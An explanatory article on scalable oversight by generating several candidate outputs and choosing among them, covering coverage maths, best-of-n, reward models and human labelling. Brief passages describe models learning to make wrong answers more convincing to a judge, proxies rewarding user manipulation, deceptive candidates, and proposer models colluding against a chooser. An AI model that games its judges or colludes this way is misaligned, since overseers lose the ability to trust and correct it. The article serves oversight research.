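# Scalable Oversight by Generating Candidates and Choosing Among Them

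## What the method is and what it assumes

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot easily judge unaided. One way to attempt this is to have a model produce several outputs, called *candidates*, for the same task and have a *chooser* pick the best one. The chooser can be a person, a person with an AI helper, or another model. The chosen output either goes to whoever asked for the work or becomes training data for the next version of the model.

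*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) a definition of the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. That definition concerns the quantity of oversight, while later ones put more weight on the overseer's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Either problem can occur without the other. A company with ten million easy answers to grade lacks time, while a mathematician with a machine's 400-page proof may have plenty of time and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts both as reasons why human supervision scales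 badly, since an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or outside the reviewer's expertise.

### Why training needs a choice

Training improves a model only when some signal separates better outputs from worse ones. In the game of Go, a short program can provide that signal by applying the rules to determine who won, and in photograph labelling, a person can provide it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call these "algorithmic" and "human" training signals, and add a class of tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. Nobody can demonstrate the right answer to these tasks, and no single person can understand enough of the situation to judge an attempt. Several years of growth figures might eventually show that an economic policy worked, but that is far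 too slow for training.

For some tasks, people can recognize a good result but cannot produce one. The method grew out of such tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. It is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, and it is hard for a person to steer a robot with many joints and a non-human body through one. But people can easily pick the better of two short clips, and about an hour of such feedback was enough to train the robot.

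### The loop

The procedure has five steps.

1. State the task. The contractors who gave feedback in the 2017 experiments got a description of one or two sentences.
2. Draw candidates from the model. In 2017 these were clips of the agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long, shown in pairs. For a language model they are usually several answers to the same prompt.
3. Choose. The contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and could also mark a tie or decline to compare.
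4. Use the pick, or train on it.
5. Repeat with the improved model, drawing new candidates and choosing again.

Training by trial and error needs far more judgments than people can give, so Christiano and colleagues used a *reward model*, a model trained on people's recorded choices to score each candidate in their place. People then had to give feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. A *judge model* is a different kind of stand-in, a language model prompted or trained to compare or grade candidates.

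The fifth step matters because a reward model fitted to early choices is trained only on early outputs. As training changes the agent, it produces behaviour unlike anything people have compared, and the model's scores for that behaviour are extrapolations. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

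### Selecting at the time of use, or training

For the chooser, the two options in step four involve the same work. For the model they are very different.

Selecting at the time of use does not change the model. The standard form is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates and keeps the one the chooser ranks highest. With n = 16, every request takes sixteen generations and a round of judging, and this work never decreases because the model does not learn from earlier choices. But the arrangement is easy to undo. If the chooser turns out to favour long-winded answers, the operator can replace it without having to repair the model.

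The operator can use the choices to train the model, either to imitate the chosen outputs or to produce outputs that score well under a reward model fitted to the choices. Most of the work is then done once, during training, and later requests can use a single sample. But training also builds the chooser's mistakes into the model's weights, so they affect outputs that no chooser will review.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured one case of this. They had language models write answer keys, then used those keys as the reward in training. Compared with training on the reference key, accuracy was 1.9 points lower on a task with a complete, mechanically exact reference and 18.5 points lower on a task about synonyms. The larger figure depends on WordNet, a lexical database that omits some genuine synonyms, so the smaller one is the safer estimate of the effect's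 size. Accuracy was lower in all six paired runs on each task.

Both uses change the distribution of outputs, and *KL divergence* measures by how much. If p(y) is the probability of output y under the original model and q(y) is its probability after selection or training, then KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 nat means that outputs drawn from q are about 2.7 times as likely as they were under p, taking the geometric mean. Best-of-n has a KL divergence even though the model never changes, because the selected answers are a skewed sample of the model's answers.

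### Three assumptions

Everything rests on three conditions, and a person running the procedure should be able to say why each holds for the task at hand.

The first assumption is that at least one of the n candidates is good enough. The probability of this is called *coverage*. Choosing a candidate doesn't improve it, so if sixteen answers all misread the question in the same way, the chosen answer does too.

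Second, judging an answer has to be easier than producing one. If recognising a right answer takes as much skill as writing it, people gain nothing by choosing among candidates instead of writing the answer, and they cannot supervise work they could not have done themselves.

The third condition is that the chooser's preference tracks quality. The degree to which it does is the *selection signal*. A chooser who picks at random has no selection signal, so best-of-100 with that chooser is equivalent to a single draw. The *proxy score* is what the chooser measures, and *true quality* is what the people in charge want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is a reasonable proxy for long-term benefit until someone maximises it. The easiest way to get a high rating may then be to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate the users. *Overoptimisation*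 means selecting so hard on the proxy score that true quality levels off or declines.

The third condition is separate from the second because a judgement can be quick, confident and wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how a model trained against a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Judging is then no harder than before, but the verdicts are much less reliable. Human choosers can also err, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that people who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not. The only protection is to compare some picks with *gold labels*, which are trusted verdicts from experts, tests or later outcomes.

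### Is judging easier than producing?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. To check a completed sudoku, you confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. This takes a few minutes and no talent, however long the puzzle took to solve. *The P vs NP problem* uses sudoku to introduce a major open question in mathematics, which is whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

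*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its research programme on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. Jan Leike later defended this assumption at length in an essay on OpenAI's approach, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He notes that spectators can follow who is winning a match they could never play in, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in all, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77 per cent of the time.

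At a conference that accepts one paper in four, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of papers, so only about 15 points of the 77 per cent agreement are above chance. Those points contain some signal, obtained with little effort. But two committees can also agree because they share a prejudice, so 77 per cent is not the rate at which reviewers are right.

Language models show the asymmetry too, and researchers call it the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likens its factual form to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a small language model trained on pairs of routes through a network. In each pair, only one route visited every point once and returned to its start. The model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning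 to produce valid ones. Chen and colleagues gave models lists of words and a rule, and scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions. Scores for judging words one at a time rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest, while scores for writing out the whole set of qualifying words rose from 0.26 to 0.48. These models answered in one pass, but when GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, the gap on such rule-based tasks shrank from 0.259 to 0.008. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the task and on how much the model reasons before producing an answer.

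The advantage also disappears on some tasks, such as writing a literature review on a medical treatment. A reader can check that each cited study exists and is summarized fairly, but she cannot tell from the page whether the review has left out a study that would have changed its conclusion. To find out, she has to search the literature, which is most of the work of writing the review. Comparing several candidates helps a little, but it only reveals a missing study if at least one of them cites it.

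Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted errors in answer keys and had models review them. The reviewers caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After a correction for false alarms on faultless keys, the detection margin was 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions, and the margin for omissions is statistically compatible with zero. The reviewers were models and the material was word lists, so the ratio may not hold for people reading medical reviews. But the difference arises because a reviewer can see an added item on the page and has to think of a missing one, which is also true for people.

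Leike's essay lists other exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is your signature. If a reviewer must not run a piece of code because it might contain a trojan, rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding a well-hidden flaw. Candidates built to deceive may also be much harder to judge than honest ones.

Leike and colleagues had already conceded another exception, for questions with very few possible answers. Both candidate answers to a yes-or-no question are known in advance, so the entire task is picking the right one. Their remedy is to ask for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. The exception also applies to the method's own choosing step, because "is A better than B?" is a yes-or-no question. The chooser has to give reasons, because a verdict alone doesn't make it easier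 to check whether the choice was right.

### Models that help people judge

In 2018 several groups proposed using models to make judging easier. An *assistant* is a model that helps a chooser, for example by pointing out flaws, without making the choice. A *critique* is a written statement of a specific flaw in a candidate. The missing study illustrates why this might work. Finding it takes a search, but once an assistant has named it, the reader can look it up in a minute. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike makes the same argument about software bugs and adds that if evaluation is easier than generation, the assistant's job is also easier to supervise than the original task. However, critiques cannot show that a candidate has no flaws, so a reader who has confirmed three omissions still does not know whether there is a fourth.

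The proposals provide this help in different ways. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones. Iterated amplification builds a training signal by combining answers to easier subproblems. It depends on *task decomposition*, which means splitting a task into subtasks whose answers help someone perform or judge the whole. In a *leaf task*, someone works directly on source material, for example by summarising a single chapter. In a *composition task*, someone works on the answers to lower subtasks, for example by merging the chapter summaries into a summary of the book.

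Plain learning from human comparisons has long been routine. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on roughly 50,000 comparisons, according to Leike's essay, and also trained ChatGPT on human preferences. Use of the assisted versions is much less documented. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether the 2018 proposals work for research tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise, and as of October 2026 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Laboratories do not publish everything about how they train their models, so undocumented use is possible, but the public evidence comes from experiments.

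## Producing the candidates: how many and how different

We assume for now that the chooser always picks the best candidate. This gives a ceiling on what selection can add, and the ceiling depends only on the candidates. Real choosers make mistakes, and quality can then fall as the number of candidates, n, grows, as Yu, Wu and Block found in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

### Coverage of a single task

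Let p be the probability that one candidate is good enough, and draw n candidates independently from the same model. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A perfect chooser succeeds exactly when at least one candidate is good enough, so its success rate equals coverage. If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.05 of being good enough, coverage is 56 per cent with 16 candidates and 96 per cent with 64. Reaching 95 per cent coverage takes 59 candidates when p is 0.05 and roughly 3,000 when p is 0.001, or about 3/p for small p.

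The nth candidate helps only if it succeeds where all the earlier ones failed, which has probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). This probability shrinks with every draw. But doubling the number of candidates adds more coverage than the previous doubling did if coverage is below about 62 per cent before the doubling, and less if it is above that. At p = 0.05, going from 8 to 16 candidates adds 22 percentage points, from 16 to 32 adds 25, from 32 to 64 adds 16, and from 64 to 128 adds 4.

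Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, using models that are now far out of date. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that come with tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model also solved more than single attempts with GPT-4o and cost less, at 29.6 per cent for $10.80 in total compared with 24 per cent for $39.

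Coverage can be estimated from a log of draws. If N draws on a task include c right answers, the coverage at k draws is 1 − (N−c choose k)/(N choose k), the share of all possible sets of k draws that contain a right answer. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/N)^k gives values that are too low on average. The verdicts in the log also have to be reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution, and more draws give bad solutions more chances to pass such tests. Their results were similar when they excluded those problems.

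### Why a set of tasks does worse than the formula

If a model had a 5 per cent success rate on every task, 64 candidates would cover about 96 per cent of the tasks. Coverage will probably be much lower when 5 per cent is an average across tasks. Suppose the success rate is 10 per cent on half of the tasks and zero on the other half. The average is still 5 per cent, but 64 candidates cover only about 50 per cent of the tasks, and generating more adds almost nothing.

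*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that average coverage is always below what the formula gives for the average p, unless every task has the same p. The function (1 − p)^n curves upwards, so spreading out the values of p raises the average failure rate. Bay and Yearick also analysed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 competition maths problems. About 27 per cent of single attempts were right. At that rate the formula gives 96 per cent coverage after ten draws, but measured coverage after all 256 was 88 per cent.

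Bay and Yearick found almost no sign that repeated attempts at the same problem influence one another. The model's success rate on a given problem barely changed between five separate sessions, with a correlation of 0.0007, so the attempts behaved like independent draws with a fixed probability of success for that problem. Independent attempts can still repeat the same answers, and the 256 answers to a typical problem were as concentrated as if the model had chosen evenly among about thirteen.

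The hardest tasks also make average coverage climb slowly. On each problem, a fixed number of extra draws halves the failure rate, about 14 when the success rate per draw, p, is 0.05. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on 128 maths problems. But the average failure rate over those problems fell only as a power law, roughly n^(−b) after n draws, because some problems had tiny success rates and remained unsolved long after the rest. Under a power law, each halving of the failure rate requires multiplying the number of draws by a fixed factor, which is four if b is 0.5. The exponent b depends on how the tasks' success rates are distributed near p = 0, so anyone planning a budget should record successes for each task separately. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the exponent with about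 a tenth of the usual error by fitting the distribution of success rates instead of the average curve.

Newer models show the same pattern. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems with checkable answers. One run solved 29 per cent of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46 per cent. The five doublings from one run to 32 added 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. If every problem had had p = 0.29, coverage would have been practically complete. Epoch AI then ran each of ten unsolved problems another 100 times, and no run succeeded. Faulty problems may account for part of the plateau, since a correct answer would not match a wrong answer key.

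Drawing eight candidates can be well worthwhile. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the point on a screen that matched an instruction. A perfect chooser among eight samples was 5.1 to 11.0 points more accurate than greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). When greedy decoding missed the correct point but the eight samples included it, it often appeared only once or twice among them.

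The most expensive recent example has a nearly perfect chooser. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, written in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra tried each problem once, for roughly $20,000 in total, and solved two. Repeated attempts raised the number solved to five and the total cost to over $220,000. The model solved those five in 6 of 6, 4 of 4, 2 of 4, 1 of 3 and 1 of 3 attempts, and it never solved the others, most of which got between two and five attempts. Budgets and set-ups varied, so these are not clean repeated draws, but the results look much like the half-and-half example above, with p high for a few tasks and close to zero for a great many.

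### When quality is a matter of degree

Much work varies in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. Suppose the quality of candidates follows a standard normal distribution, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The table gives the expected quality of the best of n candidates, two upper bounds, and the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model.

| n | Expected best of n | √(2(ln n − (n−1)/n)) | √(2 ln n) | Divergence, ln n − (n−1)/n, in nats |
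|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 2.04 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.88 | 3.17 |

Here each doubling of the number of candidates adds less than the one before, right from the start. The second candidate adds 0.56 standard deviations, while the last 32 candidates together add 0.27. Reaching 3 standard deviations takes more than 400 candidates.

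The looser bound has a short proof. Write M for the best of the n values. For any t > 0, exp(t·E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)], which is at most the sum of n terms that each equal exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the tighter bound for any quality distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. A generator that is usually mediocre and occasionally brilliant has heavier tails, so searching through its output can improve quality more than the table suggests.

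The divergence formula can be derived from how candidates rank among the model's outputs. Let u be the share of those outputs that a candidate beats. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over selected candidates, which equals ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u]. For the best of n, E[ln u] is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

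That argument requires a continuous ranking without ties. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. That error is negligible for long texts, where any exact wording is extremely unlikely, but it can be large for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. Ties also make the formula too high, so a chooser that can only tell passes from failures, with p = 0.05 and n = 16, moves the distribution by 1.01 nats rather than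 the 1.84 in the table.

When n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats of divergence but improves quality less than the doubling before. The chance that the selected candidate beats a fresh draw also levels off. Beirami and colleagues prove that this chance is at most n/(n+1), which is 94 per cent at n = 16 and 98.5 per cent at n = 64.

### Making candidates differ

Selection can only take advantage of differences between candidates. Suppose a share ρ of the variance in quality is common to all candidates for a task, perhaps because they all interpret the question the same way. The expected gain is then √(1 − ρ) times the value in the table. With ρ = 0.5, choosing among 64 candidates gains 1.66 standard deviations, less than choosing among 16 candidates that share no variance.

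Variety tends to lower accuracy, and on hard tasks even a small drop in accuracy can greatly reduce coverage. If p falls from 0.05 to 0.04, coverage at n = 16 drops from 56 to 48 per cent, but if p falls from 0.50 to 0.49, coverage hardly changes. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a penalty that pushes samples apart during generation. Nearly all the benefit was on problems the model had never solved. In a set of grade-school maths problems, coverage rose by 54 points on 61 such problems and did not rise on problems with a success rate above 35 per cent. In a harder set, coverage of the never-solved problems rose by only 17 points.

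Temperature is the simplest way to get variety. A language model picks each token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. If one token scores 2 points above its only rival, the model picks it 88 per cent of the time at T = 1, 98 per cent at T = 0.5 and 73 per cent at T = 2. Near T = 0 all n candidates are the same, and at high temperatures small mistakes accumulate over a long text. Changing the temperature needs no extra computation, and Brown and colleagues used no other method to get variety. But temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it may change the wording of a solution without changing the plan. The thirteen or so effective answers in Bay and Yearick's data came from sampling at T = 0.8.

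Different prompts can change the plan directly, for example by asking one candidate for a proof by induction and another for a counterexample. Somebody has to write these prompts and check that none of them does much worse than the original. Different prompts also require more computation, because a computer can process a shared prompt once and reuse the work for all n candidates. Bay and Yearick cite earlier work in which varied prompts improved best-of-n. They also specified a test of temperature and prompt variation in advance, but left running it to later research.

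Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs suggest that using different models adds less variety than one would hope. Epoch pooled 127 runs of many models in six groups, and together they solved 57 per cent of the problems. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 had solutions from at least two groups. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved fourteen. ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search, so a difference in available information may matter more than a difference in developer.

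Mixing models also splits a fixed number of draws among them. Suppose one model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each draw and another cannot solve it at all. Eight draws from each give 34 per cent coverage, while sixteen from the capable model give 56 per cent. Mixing protects against choosing the wrong model when we don't know which one is capable.

Finally, the operator can have the model list eight distinct approaches to the problem and then write one candidate for each. Listing them adds a step, and the last approaches are likely to be weaker than the first. The operator can also show the model its earlier attempts and ask for something different, but then the model has to write the candidates one after another, each prompt is longer than the last, and an early mistake can carry over into later candidates.

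Spreading candidates evenly across valid approaches helps if one approach might be much better than the others, but not if any of them will do. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, proves that moving probability from a common valid approach to a rarer one raises the expected number of different valid approaches among the draws. Suppose two approaches work, with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. Sixteen draws will include 0.93 of the two approaches on average, or 1.12 if the probabilities are 0.05 each, but the chance of drawing at least one valid candidate is 81 per cent in both cases.

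### Open agency: separate systems propose, evaluate and act

Eric Drexler's 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model* applies the separation between proposing and choosing to AI safety. It contrasts a unitary agent, a single opaque system that forms and carries out plans, with an "open agency" that works more like an organisation. In an open agency, several generative models propose plans, and other models criticise and compare them to help people choose one. Further systems then carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks with budgets and schedules.

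In such an arrangement, the systems that propose plans cannot act on them, and people can check the behaviour of the systems that do act against an explicit plan. A harmful plan must also be chosen over its rivals before anything happens. However, the arrangement can be slower to respond when events depart from the plan. An agent that does everything itself can adapt at once, while an open agency may have to go back for another decision. That delay is tolerable when designing a power station but much less so when repelling an attack on a computer network.

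The protection also depends on real differences between the rivals. One model playing all three roles under three prompts could put the same error into the proposals and their evaluation. Proposers that coordinated could all submit plans with the same harmful feature, leaving the chooser no better option. Drexler has argued that such collusion would be hard to sustain among systems with different training and information and no shared memory. Diversity is therefore needed for safety as well as for coverage. The overlap in the FrontierMath results is a reason not to assume that models from different developers will provide it.

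### What the generator does not offer

Best-of-n can only return outputs that the original model generated. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the chance of finding a rare output depends on its probability under that model and on the number of samples. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per programming problem from models in the Pythia family, and none of the models solved any of the problems. For each problem, this puts the probability that a single sample is correct below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence, though it doesn't prove that the probability is zero. At that rate, it usually makes sense to look for another generator.

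A stronger generator can beat a large number of draws from a weaker one. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent in one evaluation on the problems where 32 pooled runs of GPT-5 had reached 46 per cent. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems on the benchmark's hardest tier, whereas all earlier models together had solved 13. Progress on the Erdős problems was similar. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

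The limit is harder to notice when the candidates are good apart from one flaw they all share. Suppose a company asks for sixteen plans to secure its network, and every plan assumes that attackers come from outside. Even if the chooser picks the best plan, the company will have no defence against a dishonest employee. Another sixteen plans from the same prompt will probably have the same gap. Training on the choices won't close it either, because both plans in every comparison have the flaw, so no choice can favour a plan without it. The chooser therefore needs to be able to reject the whole set, and someone then has to change the prompt, the model or the information the model works from.

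## Having people choose, and learning from their choices

Human choosers get part of the benefit that a perfect chooser would get from the candidates. How much they get depends on what the operator asks them to judge and how carefully someone checks their work. Two early OpenAI projects documented this in detail. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) paid people to compare answers from a model that could search the web.

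### Running the comparisons

The people in charge should start by judging some candidates themselves. Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries, hired a few labellers (the people paid to choose), and talked through their disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. They had seen the result of not doing this in an earlier summarisation project, where labellers favoured summaries that copied text from the source, and training on their choices produced summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers did not.

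Written criteria need an order of priority, because often neither candidate is better on all of them. In one of the Reddit posts, a woman feared that trying on wedding dresses would make her cry about her absent mother. One summary included more of her situation but also a false claim that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

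It also helps to ask labellers a narrower question. Nakano and colleagues asked them to judge whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference, rather than to research whether it was true. People agree more readily on whether a claim is supported, but an answer can pass this test while citing only one side of the evidence.

The labeller then sees two or more candidates in random order, because if the new model's output always came first, any habit of favouring the first candidate would be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers write down their interpretation of each summary before reading the post, since an ambiguous sentence is hard to notice once you know what its author meant.

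Next the labeller records a preference and its strength. The summarisation project used a nine-point confidence scale, and the WebGPT project used five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". A scale with no middle option forces a choice, so some of the recorded preferences will be arbitrary. Training often discards the strength. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better" and counted a tie as half a vote for each answer.

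To measure agreement, some labellers have to judge the same pairs. In the summarisation project, 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Picking at random would produce 50 per cent agreement. In the WebGPT project, labellers agreed with researchers 74 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent.

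Two people can disagree this often even when both are fairly reliable. Suppose one candidate in each pair really is better, and each judge independently picks it with probability a. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 72 per cent of the time, as labellers did across the summarisation data, a is 0.83. A majority of three such judges would be right 92 per cent of the time and would agree with a fourth judge 78 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured almost the same rise, from 72 to 77 per cent agreement with researchers, when they took the majority of three labels. They still collected a single label for most pairs, because the same money then covers three times as many pairs.

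The last step is to retrain the labellers. Stiennon and colleagues showed theirs the cases where they had disagreed with others, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. They also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standards people apply, by including in most batches some comparisons between summaries from one unchanging model and human-written ones. A change in the model's win rate would have meant that the labellers' standards had changed, but it stayed roughly constant. Even low-confidence labels improved the reward model, though less than confident ones did, and leaving out the labellers with poorer agreement made no useful difference.

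### Pairs, rankings and ratings

An operator can ask a labeller to choose between two candidates, rank several, or score each one. The table shows how many judgements each method needs. The count for ranking is based on the assumption that the labeller builds the order by comparing two candidates at a time.

| Method | Judgements for 4 candidates | Judgements for 16 candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
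| Knockout of pairs | 3 | 15 | The best candidate |
| Every pair | 6 | 120 | A choice for every pair |
| Ranking | 5 | about 45 | A full order |
| Rating | 4 | 16 | A score for each candidate |

Rankings are efficient, since five judgements on four candidates yield six pairs for training. But if the labeller misreads one candidate, the three pairs that include it may all be wrong. Rankings also need their own measure of agreement. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to check that four data-visualisation specialists shared a standard before treating their consensus as a reference.

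Ratings need the fewest judgements, but they are noisier when different people rate different candidates, because some people are more generous than others. A person's generosity cancels out if she judges both candidates, but if two people rate one candidate each, the difference in scores includes the difference between their standards. When standards vary as much between people as one person's ratings vary by chance, this doubles the variance of the difference in scores.

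Comparisons have a different weakness, since the better of two bad answers still wins. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes relative judgements as the usual training data and ratings as a supplement, and notes that the chosen answer in a comparison often isn't correct, only better than the alternative. This is another reason to let the chooser reject the whole set.

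The time a judgement takes depends far more on the task than on the format. The 2017 contractors compared two clips of a simulated robot in a few seconds. A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, not much less than the fifteen or so needed to research and write an answer. At ten minutes a comparison, a knockout among 64 answers would take one person more than ten hours per question, so selection on that scale needs a model that can judge in place of the labellers.

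### Fitting a reward model to choices

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each candidate a positive strength p and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as p = exp(r) and dividing through by exp(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Here r is the candidate's score. If two candidates' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is predicted to win 73 per cent of choices. A gap of 2 raises that to 88 per cent, and a gap of 0.2 lowers it to 55 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these predictions unchanged, so a score has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by setting the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

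Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and 55 of 100 prefer B to answer C. The model fits these results with a score gap of ln(73/27), or about 1.0, between A and B, and a gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2, between B and C. The gap between A and C is then about 1.2, so the model predicts that 77 per cent of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

A reward model extends this to candidates that nobody has seen. Engineers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of a task and candidate into one number. They then adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

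loss = −ln[1/(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))].

If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the score gap is 2.7 times as large. Pairs the model already gets right by a wide margin have little effect on training. When a person judges the two answers tied, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices, and it is lowest when the scores are equal.

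The score gap measures how predictable people's choices are, not how much better one answer is. If two answers are identical except for one obvious typing error, nearly everyone will choose the clean one, so the gap will be large. Two proposed treatments for a rare disease might differ greatly in value, yet the gap could be near zero because the labellers cannot tell which is better.

Small gaps are also hard to measure. When labels on a pair split 55 to 45, it takes nearly 400 of them for a 95 per cent confidence interval to exclude an even split, compared with fewer than 20 when they split 73 to 27. A reward model avoids this problem by pooling evidence from many similar pairs, but no model can predict individual choices on a 55–45 pair correctly more than 55 per cent of the time. A reward model's accuracy should therefore be compared with how often labellers agree with one another. On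 news summaries, which it had not been trained on, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues matched labellers' choices 66.5 per cent of the time, while labellers matched each other 66.9 per cent of the time.

### Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues started with a language model trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They had labellers make about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted reward models to these comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model to score higher. The training reward was the reward model's score minus a penalty, β ln[q(y)/p(y)], where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of summary y under the original and the trained model. Averaged over the trained model's outputs, the penalty is β times the KL divergence of the trained model from the original. The penalty made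 the model less likely to produce summaries unlike any that the labellers had compared.

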